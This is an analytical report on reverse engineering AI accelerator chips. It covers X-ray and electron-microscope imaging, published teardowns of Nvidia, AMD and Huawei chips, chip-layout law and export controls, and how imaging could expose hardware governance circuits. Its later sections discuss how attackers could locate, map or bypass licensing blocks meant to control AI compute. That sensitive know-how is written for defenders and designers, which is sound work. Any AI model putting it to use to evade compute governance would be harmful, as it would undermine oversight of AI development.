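X-rays can pass through a chip's wiring, so in principle analysts can map it without removing any layers, but no X-ray lens can focus finely enough to resolve it. Ptychography replaces the lens with computation. Researchers move the sample through the beam in small steps, with each illuminated spot overlapping the last, and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at every step. Because of the overlaps, each part of the sample contributes to several patterns, and software searches for the one structure that would produce all of them. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

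The method needs an intense, orderly beam, which usually comes from a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) reports that in 2017 a team at the Swiss Light Source imaged a piece of a 22 nm Intel processor it had bought for about $50. The team cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide so that enough X-rays could pass through it, and imaged it at a resolution of 15 nm.

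They then found a way to leave the chip in one piece. A die is far too thick for the beam to pass through edge-on, so they tilted it and rotated it in that position, a method they call laminography. They used it to image a 16 nm chip. A region 0.3 mm square took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm, and a region 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at 19 nm.

If time grows in proportion to area, the 19 nm scan would take about 460 years for the 107 mm² phone chip and 3,500 years for the 814 mm² accelerator. Levi and Aeppli called a complete scan at the highest resolution impractical. They hoped that better X-ray sources and optics would deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays. If speed rose by the same factor, the times would fall to 17 days and about four months. But a resolution of 19 nm is still too coarse for the Kirin 9030's finest wires, some of which are less than 22 nm wide with even narrower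 gaps between them.

The record resolution of 4 nm was set in 2024 on a piece of a 7 nm chip. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains that the beam had been wobbling slightly and blurring the data. The team took many short exposures at each point, used software to sort them by beam position, and added up those that matched. The resulting image was fine enough to show transistors as well as wires.

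This result came from a sample less than 5 micrometres across, which the researchers had cut out with an ion beam, rather than from an intact chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). One of Petrie's security blocks, at 19 micrometres square, has the area of at least 18 such samples, which would take a month of beam time at the 2024 speed.

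Anthony Levi, a member of the team, was more optimistic. He said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that after a few upgrades there would be "no real barrier" to selling non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. In *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging*, Holler and Guizar-Sicairos already invite scientists and companies from anywhere in the world to use their instrument.

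A year after the record, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods were still too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They planned to save time by skipping measurements that the regular, layered structure of chips makes redundant. Other researchers are improving the software that turns scattered X-rays into images. *BeST* (2026) tests a new reconstruction method at a synchrotron in Hamburg on a selected region of a 40 nm microcontroller, which the researchers had thinned from the back.

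Smaller X-ray machines fit in an ordinary laboratory but produce coarser images. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (2022) demonstrated a machine that resolved 160 nm features in six layers of a chip, using an electron microscope's beam to create a tiny X-ray source next to the sample. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) also worked with 160 nm features and focused on speeding up the measurement, because chip factories need results within about a day. Features of that size are nearly five times the pitch of the Kirin 9030's finest wires, so these machines can map the upper wiring of a modern processor but not the connections between its transistors.

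## AI accelerators that have already been taken apart

Teardown firms have sold analyses of every generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips from the A100 to the B200, and of several chips from AMD and Huawei. Any governance functions added to an accelerator would therefore be in a kind of product that commercial laboratories already open and measure.

### The published record

The oldest Huawei accelerator in this record is the Ascend 910 of 2019. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers a chip from an Atlas 300T accelerator card and attributes it to TSMC's N7+ process. Yole Group examined the package, processor die and memory of Nvidia's A100, and both firms then studied its successor, the H100. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process* maps the die, and its *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball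 Grid Array* measures the package. Yole Group's *Nvidia H100 Tensor Core GPU* combines X-ray images, cross-sections and an estimate of manufacturing cost. Yole's next study, *NVIDIA GPU H200 Hopper*, pays more attention to layout and identifies the computing blocks, caches and memory interfaces on the die.

TechInsights' floorplan reports contain more than a labelled photograph. The outline of one report on the B200, *nVIDIA Blackwell GB100/GB102 Digital Floorplan Analysis*, lists cross-section images, the process node, the foundry, critical dimensions and a gate count. The gate count is a total and does not show how the gates are connected. *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* has similar contents. For AMD's later MI350X, TechInsights published *AMD Instinct MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) and, six days later, *AMD Instinct MI350X Processor Floorplan Analysis*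 (2025).

The most detailed published study of how an accelerator is made appears to be TechInsights' *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025), which uses scanning and transmission electron microscopes to study the B200 die from the transistors up through the wiring. Yole Group's *NVIDIA GB10 APU TSMC CoWoS-R* covers the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark. Its methods include delayering, which is also the first step in circuit extraction, but Yole doesn't list a netlist among the results.

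TechInsights (2025) reported that it had analysed Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024 and had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C by August 25, 2025.

| Accelerator | Process | Firm and date | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | TSMC N7+ | TechInsights, no date listed | Floorplan |
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC 7 nm | Yole Group, no date listed | Package and dies |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 4N | TechInsights and Yole Group, no dates listed | Floorplan, package, cost |
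| Nvidia H200 | TSMC N4 | Yole Group, no date listed | Floorplan, package, cost |
| AMD MI300X | TSMC, node in paid report | TechInsights, no date listed | Floorplan, cost |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | TSMC 7 nm | TechInsights, 2024 | Package and die |
| Nvidia B200 | TSMC 4NP | TechInsights, 2025 | Package, floorplan, process |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | TSMC 7 nm | TechInsights, 2025 | Dies and memory |
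| AMD MI350X | TSMC 3 nm and 6 nm | TechInsights, October 2025 | Package, floorplan |
| Nvidia GB10 | TSMC 3 nm | TechInsights, March 2026, and Yole Group, 2026 | Floorplan, package, delayering |

None of this published work is a circuit extraction. TechInsights sells extraction as a separate service, and a client who had paid to have an accelerator's circuits extracted would have little reason to announce it. The table omits Google's TPUs because TechInsights has based its coverage of them on Google's own disclosures, as in *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details* and *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026).

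### The TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

When TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B in 2024, it found a die made by TSMC, on a 7 nm process according to TrendForce. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020, which made SMIC the obvious candidate to make its later accelerators. Tom's Hardware credited SMIC with the 910B in an article about die photographs from a hobbyist called Kurnalsalts.

In a story carried by The Japan Times (2024), a person familiar with the matter said that TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them, and that TSMC then told the US Commerce Department. Accounts of the timing conflict. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* dates the findings to October 9 and says TSMC heard of them on October 23. But on October 22, SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) was already describing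 TSMC's notice to Washington. The Japan Times story's source put that notice a couple of weeks earlier, so TSMC must have known by about the time the findings came out.

TSMC also notified the Taiwanese government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Reuters' sources said Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in the 910B. By then, the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. A statement from Congress demanded "immediate answers" from the department's export-control bureau and from TSMC about the scale of the problem.

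TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was not aware of any investigation into itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. The article also says TSMC had uncovered an attempt to order the 910B through a proxy and had refused the work. That refusal does not explain how the die ended up in a finished Huawei product. TSMC's statement that it had not supplied Huawei could still be narrowly true if it had shipped the dies to an intermediary.

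A teardown of one chip could not show how many such dies Huawei had. According to TrendForce, sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million, enough for a million Ascend 910Cs at two dies each. SemiAnalysis later estimated the stockpile at 2.9 million. If either figure is close, Huawei's accelerator sales were poor evidence of what SMIC could manufacture. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by TechPowerUp, wrote that TSMC had made the dies for the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs.

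### The dies and memory of the Ascend 910C

TechInsights' results for the 910C became public on October 3, 2025. The firm had examined multiple samples and found dies from TSMC and memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* reported that the memory was HBM2E. This is an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies.

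TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the same ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. A repost of Bloomberg's story, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, quotes the reply. TSMC's explanation is plausible because Huawei builds a 910C by packaging two 910B dies together.

Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* described all the foreign parts as smuggled, but, as with the Mate 60 Pro, the teardown could not establish how Huawei got the memory. CSIS, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, argued that Huawei had time to stockpile HBM legally, because plans for a countrywide US ban leaked in August 2024 and the ban took effect only in December. But stricter rules had covered sales to Huawei itself since 2020. Whether the purchases were legal depends on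 who sold the memory, to whom and when.

### How analysts identify a manufacturer

TechInsights has not said publicly which features led it to identify TSMC as the manufacturer, but a cross-section could distinguish between the two likely foundries, TSMC and SMIC. The 6 nm difference in gate pitch between SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N7 adds up to 60 nm over ten gates, which is easy to see in an electron microscope. The two processes also differ in cell height and diffusion breaks.

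The lower wiring could provide another clue, depending on which TSMC process made the die. SMIC's N+2 has three M1 wires for every two gates. Ahmad and Wagner list only a few TSMC processes with that ratio, including N7+, which was used for the original Ascend 910. The ratio would therefore distinguish an N+2 die from an N7 die but not from an N7+ die.

Memory is often easier to trace because its makers mark their dies. In one Kirin 9030 package, STEEL's analysts found the letters "SEC" on a memory die and identified it as a Samsung part, the K4L2E165YD. The part number also indicated the manufacturing process. Markings on another package showed that the memory was made by CXMT and packaged in week 45 of 2025.

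The origin of a package does not establish where the dies inside it came from. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* compares two versions of a Huawei server processor whose packages came from different countries and used different technologies but contained the same silicon.

### How accelerators differ from phone chips

Accelerator dies are much larger than phone processor dies. Epoch AI, a research group, puts each of the 910C's two logic dies at about 665 square millimetres, six times the area of the Kirin 9000S. The extra area slows a full circuit extraction but hardly affects technology analysis. An analyst who wants only one block can avoid most of the extra work but must search a larger area to find it.

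Many accelerators also contain several dies. The MI350X has eight compute dies on top of two input/output dies, according to NAND Research's *AMD Instinct MI350*. TSMC makes the two types on different processes, so a full study requires two technology analyses.

An accelerator with several copies of the same die also provides spare samples. Extracting a chip with 15 metal layers takes 16 samples, which could come from one server with eight B200s, assuming the two processor dies in each package are identical. Two MI350Xs also contain 16 compute dies, though the analyst would have to separate them from the dies underneath without damage.

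Figures for one die are easy to confuse with figures for the whole package. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) attributes 208 billion transistors to a single B200 die, but that figure almost certainly covers both dies. Otherwise, one B200 die would have 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, on a die of about the same size and a closely related process.

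Stacked memory is less of an obstacle to a teardown in an accelerator than in a phone, because the accelerator's HBM sits beside the processor instead of on top of it. In its first findings on the B200, TechInsights (2025) identified SK Hynix as the HBM supplier and described eight stacks, each with eight memory dies above a controller die. The 192-gigabyte capacity works out to 3 gigabytes per memory die, 50 percent more than in the previous generation.

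The processor and memory usually sit on an interposer, a layer that carries fine wires between them. The H100 has a single large silicon interposer. The B200 uses small silicon bridges instead, as TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* explains. Either design gives the analyst another part to detach and examine, but TechInsights described the bridges only 11 days after announcing that it had a B200.

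Dies bonded directly on top of each other are harder to separate. In the MI300X, hybrid bonding joins the compute dies to the dies below without solder. TechInsights still reported the process node, wiring layers and critical dimensions. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* describes similar work on Apple's M5 Pro, whose stacked dies face each other.

STEEL's paid teardown of an optical engine is further evidence that stacking does not stop a capable laboratory from taking a chip apart. The engine used TSMC's COUPE design, which places an electrical die directly on a photonic die that handles light, according to Design & Reuse's *Silicon Photonics Race Intensifies as TSMC Targets 2026 COUPE Production* (2026). STEEL completed the job within the roughly 18 months it had spent building its laboratory. Ahmad and Wagner gave no results or timings for the teardown, so it is unknown how much detail the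 team recovered.

None of the accelerators in the table is known to have power wiring on the back of the die. The closest example of a chip that does is Intel's Panther Lake, which TechInsights had analysed by March 2026. Backside power adds little work to a technology analysis, because a single cross-section can cut through the wiring on both sides of the transistors. It would add more work to circuit extraction, because analysts would have to strip a second stack of metal.

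### Getting hold of a sample

A single H100 cost $30,000 to $40,000 in April 2024, according to *Tech Talk* (2024), and newer accelerators often come inside a complete server. TechInsights took its B200 from a Supermicro server that held eight of them, and its MI350X from another Supermicro server. It has not said whether it bought or borrowed the servers. At the H100's price, eight accelerators would cost $240,000 to $320,000, which is a large sum for one report. But TechInsights can sell several reports from the same server, need not destroy all eight chips, and also tests the performance of working servers.

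Huawei's accelerators are scarcer outside China, but SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both the 910B and the 910C. It did not say how they got them.

Google's TPUs are harder to buy because Google has mainly run them in its own data centres. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how more outside customers now use them. This would make samples easier to obtain only if customers received the hardware instead of renting time on it.

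A client with early access can also supply the part. TSMC expected to begin volume production of COUPE in 2026, and STEEL had finished its teardown by June, so the sample may have come from the client before such engines were widely available.

For accelerators, finding a sample can take longer than analysing it. Nvidia launched the B200's server platform in March 2024, but TechInsights did not announce that it had a B200 until April 3, 2025, in *Inside Blackwell* (2025). It published its first findings on April 14 (13 months after the launch), a floorplan on May 15, and the process analysis on November 24 (20 months after the launch).

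TechInsights was quicker with the MI350X, publishing its reports in October 2025, about four months after AMD launched the chip. Phones are easier to get, and TechInsights identified the manufacturing process of the Mate 60 Pro's main chip within six days of the phone going on sale.

### Accelerators released in 2026

By early December 2026, no firm appeared to have published a physical teardown of Nvidia's Rubin, AMD's MI455X or Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Given how long the B200 took, this is weak evidence of how hard the new chips are to analyse. STEEL gave a talk on July 28 about tracing data through "a modern AI accelerator" down to its silicon, but DAC's listing, *Decoding from Token to Lithography* (2026), does not name the chip.

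Chipmakers also disclose some of what a floorplan report would contain. Nvidia showed Rubin's die layout at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, according to ServeTheHome. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* relays AMD's description of how the chip's eight compute dies sit on two larger ones. These disclosures show the main blocks, but a designer could leave a small security block unlabelled.

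Researchers can learn something about an accelerator's layout without opening it. Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR in March (TrendForce, *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*, 2026). Seven months later, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) described timing tests on a working chip. Each memory read supplied the address of the next, so a core had to finish one read before starting another. The delay was 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks of work but 391 with 64, which suggested that the chip had 56 cores of that type and that any extra blocks had to wait for a free core. When Shan and Patel compared how long each core took to reach the same addresses, the cores fell into two groups that matched the chip's two dies.

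These tests show which parts share resources, but not where those parts lie on the die or which foundry made it. Shan and Patel call the positions in their diagram schematic. Epoch AI expects the 950 series to depend much more on SMIC than the 910C did. It suggests that Huawei shrank each logic die to about 400 square millimetres because large dies have low yields on a less mature process.

That effect could be strong. Under the random-defect formula, at 0.65 fatal defects per square centimetre, the density that would give the Kirin 9000S a 50 percent yield, about 7 percent of 400 mm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 1.3 percent of 665 mm² dies. Huawei can sell some of the defective dies by switching off faulty cores, and Shan and Patel found versions of the 950 with different core counts. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that low yields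 would make SMIC's N+3 process unsuitable for such large chips. A cross-section of a 950PR could show whether Huawei used N+3 anyway.

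## What the law permits and what governments restrict

Once a teardown firm has bought an accelerator, it generally does not need permission to cut it open. Lawmakers in the main chip-making countries chose to allow this when they wrote laws to protect chip designs.

### Why teardowns are lawful

The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a chip's layout, or mask work, which is the set of images that together represent the three-dimensional pattern of the chip's layers. The Act, as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, gives the layout's owner the exclusive right to reproduce it "by optical, electronic, or any other means". That wording alone would cover photographs of a stripped die, but the Act also lets anyone reproduce a layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate its techniques, circuitry, logic flow or arrangement of components.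 Engineers may then use what they learn to design an original layout and sell the resulting chips.

Circuit extraction depends on this exception, but technology analysis hardly needs it because the Act doesn't protect processes. SMIC or TSMC therefore could not use the Act to keep a gate pitch secret. Protection lasts only ten years, and it ends sooner if the owner doesn't apply for registration within two years of first selling the chip.

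The word "solely" leaves some doubt about whether the exception covers firms that sell layout images to many subscribers, although firms have sold circuit reports since the 1980s. Karadağ and colleagues list unresolved legal limits on sharing data as one of the three main structural barriers to academic research on reverse engineering. The exception probably still covers someone who studies a licensing circuit to defeat it, because Congress aimed the Act at copied layouts and did not regulate how people use what they learn.

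A European directive adopted in 1986 and Canada's Integrated Circuit Topography Act of 1990 both protect layouts for ten years and allow others to reproduce them for analysis. China's layout regulations of 2001 contain a similar exception. The Canadian law matters most to TechInsights, whose main laboratory is in Ottawa.

Trade secret law offers chip designers little more help. It protects information against people who obtain it improperly, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. An EU directive of the same year makes it lawful to learn a secret by taking apart a product that is on the market. A designer could sue someone who stole the design files of a governance circuit or bribed an employee for them, but normally has no claim against someone who reads the circuit off a lawfully bought chip.

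### Where the permission ends

Reverse engineering is not a defence to patent infringement. A laboratory can examine a patented transistor in a chip it has bought, but a manufacturer that builds the same transistor without a licence infringes the patent. Copying a layout is also unlawful, and under the US Act the owner can recover actual damages plus the copier's profits, or choose statutory damages of up to $250,000 per layout. These rules restrict competitors who want to make chips but do little to stop someone who only wants to understand how a chip works.

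Contracts can go further, because a buyer who has promised not to analyse a chip can be sued for doing so. The permission in the EU's trade secret directive also doesn't cover anyone under a valid duty not to acquire the information. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The US Act lets the owner of a genuine chip resell it without the layout owner's consent, and the next buyer may not have made the same promise.

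Laws against bypassing technical protection apply mainly to software. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works. Photographing a chip's wires doesn't circumvent anything, but breaking the encryption on its firmware might. A usage meter in firmware could therefore have more legal protection than the circuits Petrie proposes, which control access to arithmetic units rather than to a copyrighted work. In 2004, US appeals courts refused to apply the Act to a garage-door remote and to chips for printer cartridges, partly because the companies that sued were trying to control how a product was used. A government that wanted to punish people for disabling governance circuits would probably need a new law.

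### The export control on chip-imaging microscopes

The US government has restricted some of the equipment used for reverse engineering, but not the practice itself. In *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export-control entry, 3B903, for scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) designed to image chips. The bureau said that a specialised SEM can recover a chip's design and that it wanted to protect innovation in the US and other supplier countries. A companion entry, 3D907, covers software that extracts layouts from SEM images, aligns the layers and can produce a netlist.

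Exporters need a licence to send either item to any country, unless an exception applies. One exception covers countries that have adopted equivalent controls. For other sales, the bureau presumes approval for a group of close partners and denial for countries such as China and Russia.

A microscope falls under 3B903 only if it meets every condition in the entry. According to *Classification Details*, a reference page on the US control list, these include:

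- a stage that positions the sample to within 30 nm, with laser interferometry to measure its position
- a laser-based length scale to calibrate positions within each image
- the ability to collect and store images of more than 200 million pixels
- an overlap of less than 5 percent between neighbouring fields of view, and a stitching overlap below 50 nm.

Laser interferometry measures distance against the wavelength of light. A microscope that uses it records where each image belongs on the die, so analysts can join thousands of images and stack the layers with less software correction. Raith's *Large-area 3D SEM imaging* advertises such a microscope for chip analysis, and it appears to be the sort of product the entry describes.

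The US needed other countries to adopt similar rules because some equipment makers, such as Germany's Raith, are based abroad. The bureau described its controls as consistent with those of several partners, but the multilateral export-control regime had not adopted them. Japan announced restrictions on certain scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) in 2024, and the European Union added SEM equipment to its common control list in 2025.

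### What the control leaves out

The entry covers only microscopes that meet all its conditions, so it excludes any without a laser-measured stage. The 2026 text of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* also excludes general-purpose SEMs from several older entries for chip-making and inspection equipment, though most of these exclusions don't apply if the maker specially equipped the microscope for automatic pattern inspection. It lists focused ion beam systems made for "physical layout analysis" only under anti-terrorism controls, which are aimed at a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, and not at China. Separate rules can still block a sale to a blacklisted company or for a prohibited use.

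Entry 3B903 also doesn't cover transmission electron microscopes or images that someone has already made. A customer who can't import a microscope that the entry covers may still be able to buy images taken with one.

Sources disagree about how much an analyst loses by using an ordinary microscope. Raith's *Large-Area High-Resolution Imaging* claims that any standard mechanical stage will produce distorted mosaics, even with software correction. Raith has a commercial reason to say so, and Karadağ and colleagues describe researchers who join their images with custom algorithms or tools borrowed from other fields. Those methods need more overlap between images. Increasing the overlap in each direction from 5 percent to 20 percent would require about 41 percent more images, since (0.95 ÷ 0.80)² is 1.41. The extra imaging time is modest, though errors in joining the images could add more work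 later.

The US control may not slow the extraction of a single security block. One of Petrie's blocks would be about 19 micrometres wide at N+3's density, so each layer could fit in one image and need no stitching. A fast single-beam microscope could take each image in less than a second. The analyst would still have to find the block, strip the layers cleanly and align them, but a precision stage would help mainly with finding the block. The control is therefore better suited to slowing the extraction of whole chips than to protecting one small circuit.

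### China's action against TechInsights

China has tried to restrict a teardown firm directly. On October 9, 2025, its Ministry of Commerce placed TechInsights and 13 other foreign entities on its unreliable entity list. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the listed entities may not take part in trade related to China or make new investments there. Organisations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information.

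The listing also covers nine TechInsights subsidiaries and is in force, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. World Trade Scanner's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* reports that the subsidiaries include offices in the US, Europe and South Korea.

The ministry said it acted to safeguard national sovereignty and security. It accused the listed entities collectively of cooperating with Taiwan on military technology, making malicious remarks about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The last two charges fit TechInsights better than the first, which fits the anti-drone companies on the list. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) linked the listing to TechInsights' work on Huawei. The firm's findings about foreign parts in the Ascend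 910C had become public only six days earlier. But the South China Morning Post noted that the ministry had also just imposed new export controls on rare earths, so the timing may have had more to do with the wider trade dispute.

Chinese layout law does not generally require authorisation for analysis, although an analyst quoted by World Trade Scanner said it was "within expectation" that unauthorised teardowns would bring legal risk. The listing is better understood as a security measure than as a remedy for infringement.

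The listing did not stop TechInsights from analysing Chinese chips. On December 11, 2025, nine weeks after the listing, the firm identified SMIC's N+3 process in the Kirin 9030. It later published reports on the chip's packaging, process and manufacturing steps. Huawei had put the Mate 80 on sale in late November, so the first finding took about two weeks, compared with six days for the Mate 60 Pro. The listing may have made the phone harder to get, but the extra week could equally reflect a process that TechInsights had not seen before. Anyone can carry a phone across a border, so the listing could be a greater obstacle for a server accelerator that Huawei sells mainly inside China.

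The same analyst expected the listing to alarm consultancies and product reviewers based in China. Whether or not it did, public discussion of Huawei's chips continued there, and IT之家 was covering die photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro a year later. The listing also cut TechInsights off from its Chinese customers, at least in law, so anyone in China who wants to study an American accelerator now has more reason to use a domestic laboratory.

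### Whether a governance scheme could restrict imaging

The designer of a governed accelerator might try to keep samples, equipment and images away from anyone likely to attack it. It could sell only to approved customers, forbid them in the sales contract from analysing the chips, and require them to return any that fail. These terms would be more practical for accelerators than for phones, because most accelerators go to large data centres. But a contract is unlikely to deter a customer who already plans to evade the chip's licensing system, especially if a government backs that customer.

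The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, shows how slowly screening can work. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had routed restricted chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). They asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company and several affiliates only in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the official rule cites a risk of diversion but does not state that any occurred.

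Preventing teardowns would be harder still, because a laboratory could get enough dies for a full extraction from a single server, while a company that wants to train large models needs thousands of smuggled chips. A data-centre operator could report a few chips as broken and send them to a laboratory. To detect this, inspectors would have to account for every chip, including the failed ones.

Teardown firms could screen their clients too. They could refuse to extract security circuits, or warn affected companies before publishing, as TechInsights reportedly did with TSMC, the manufacturer of the Ascend 910B's die. Governments could also use foreign-investment reviews to stop a hostile buyer from acquiring TechInsights and its image library. These steps would make an attack less convenient, but they would not bind Cellixsoft in Beijing or a state laboratory, and a client could conceal its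 identity by going through a law firm or another subscriber.

Tighter equipment controls would conflict with the needs of ordinary chipmaking. Nakamae's *Electron microscopy in semiconductor inspection* describes SEM-based instruments as the main inspection tools at each stage of manufacture. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes microscopes and sample-preparation equipment, calls damage-free delayering critical for finding buried electrical faults. Hitachi High-Tech reports more than 5,800 sales of its tabletop microscopes worldwide. Those models cannot replace a chip-imaging SEM, but licensing all electron microscopes would burden thousands of laboratories that do no reverse engineering.

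Restrictions can also encourage domestic substitutes. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that reached this conclusion about Chinese technology companies in general. It may not hold for precision microscopes, because a laser-measured stage is hard to build. But a state laboratory doesn't have to wait for a Chinese equivalent if it can use more of the microscopes it already owns.

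The added delay could be substantial for a full extraction, which would take about 190 days of imaging on one fast beam instead of 5 on a 91-beam machine. Ten ordinary microscopes in parallel could cut the 190 days to 19, if the laboratory had enough samples and staff. A government that can pay for a teardown laboratory could probably afford the ten microscopes.

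## What imaging gives away about a governed accelerator, and what it does not

Neither the law nor export controls can reliably stop a determined buyer from having an accelerator imaged. The designer of a governed accelerator therefore needs to know how much the images would help someone who wants to run the chip without permission.

### Knowing a design and unlocking a chip

Imaging destroys the chip it examines, but most of what it reveals is true of every chip of the same design, because the factory prints them all with the same masks. If a teardown of one $30,000 sample shows a security circuit 3 millimetres from the edge of the die, every other copy has one in the same place, even if there are a million of them.

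Someone who wants to train a large model without a licence needs thousands of working accelerators and has to do something to each one, such as altering its circuits, giving it a forged licence or running a program that avoids its checks. Having a map of the chip does not unlock any of these accelerators. How much images help depends on the approach and on which of four abilities the attacker has.

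| Ability | What it provides | Which chips it applies to | Evidence from commercial teardowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the layout | Images of the circuits and their positions | Every chip of the design | Published for many accelerators |
| Understanding the layout | Knowledge of what each circuit does | Every chip of the design | On sale, but none published for an accelerator |
| Learning a stored secret | A key or other hidden value | Only chips that hold the same secret | None published |
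| Changing a live circuit | A working chip that behaves differently | Only the altered chip | None published |

Teardown firms have repeatedly shown that they can image the layout of a leading-edge accelerator. There is less public evidence that they can work out how its circuits function, since clients who pay for circuit extraction have little reason to publish the results. None of the firms' published accelerator reports describes reading a key from a chip, or altering a chip and running it again, but product planners and patent lawyers have little use for either.

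Some of the equipment used to image chips can also modify them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and the latter can add or remove material on a finished chip. But altering a live circuit is harder than imaging one, because an analyst who spoils a sample can use another, while an attacker has to hit the right spot on a particular chip without damaging anything around it. Teardown sales are therefore good evidence that attackers can learn a chip's layout, but weak evidence that they can change it.

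Physical barriers are less effective against an analyst who only wants images than against an attacker who needs a working accelerator afterwards. Petrie suggests placing some security circuits in hard-to-reach parts, such as the logic layer of a stack of high-bandwidth memory. The analyst can grind away whatever lies on top because they don't need the sample to survive, but the attacker can't do that without ruining the accelerator.

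Understanding a layout is most dangerous when it exposes a mistake in the design. Petrie considers a program that uses only the parts of the chip that no security circuit controls, which would run without any change to the hardware. If one team found such a gap by studying a destroyed sample, anyone could exploit it with software on every chip of that design. Petrie's defence is to audit the layout and make sure that several security circuits control every path for computation and data.

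### Why a large die does not hide small circuits

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that smaller features, more metal layers and advanced packaging can make security features harder for attackers to find. This is plausible for a chip with a single security circuit among tens of billions of transistors, since one of Petrie's security blocks would take up about one two-millionth of an H100.

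But Petrie's design has thousands of blocks. If 10,000 of them were spread evenly over an 814 mm² die, a square 0.29 mm wide would contain about one. A fast single-beam microscope could image that square in less than three minutes per layer at 5 nm per pixel. If the blocks were placed at random instead, the square would have a 37 percent chance of containing none. A square twice as wide would reduce that chance to 2 percent and still take only 11 minutes per layer to image.

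The copies would also make the circuit easier for an analyst to recognise. Extraction software already searches for recurring patterns, and a circuit that appears thousands of times in unrelated parts of a chip would stand out. Petrie suggests making several physical layouts from the same circuit description, which would make the blocks look less alike. But they would still do the same job and need wiring to send out random numbers and receive licences.

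Using many blocks is probably better than using a few. Fewer blocks would be harder to find, but an attacker would also have fewer to defeat. An analyst has to find the blocks only once, while an attacker has to defeat them on every chip.

### Rules for a chip whose layout is known

The designer should therefore assume attackers know the layout. Cryptographers have worked on a similar assumption since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

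If the layout will become known anyway, the designer may as well consider publishing the security circuit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends open designs, mainly so that chip owners can check that a governance function does not secretly pass on their data, but it acknowledges the worry that publication could help people get around the function. Secrecy does delay attackers somewhat, because extraction is slow. But it also keeps out friendly reviewers, who could find a mistake while the designer can still fix it. Attackers who find the same mistake in a finished chip can exploit it in every copy already sold.

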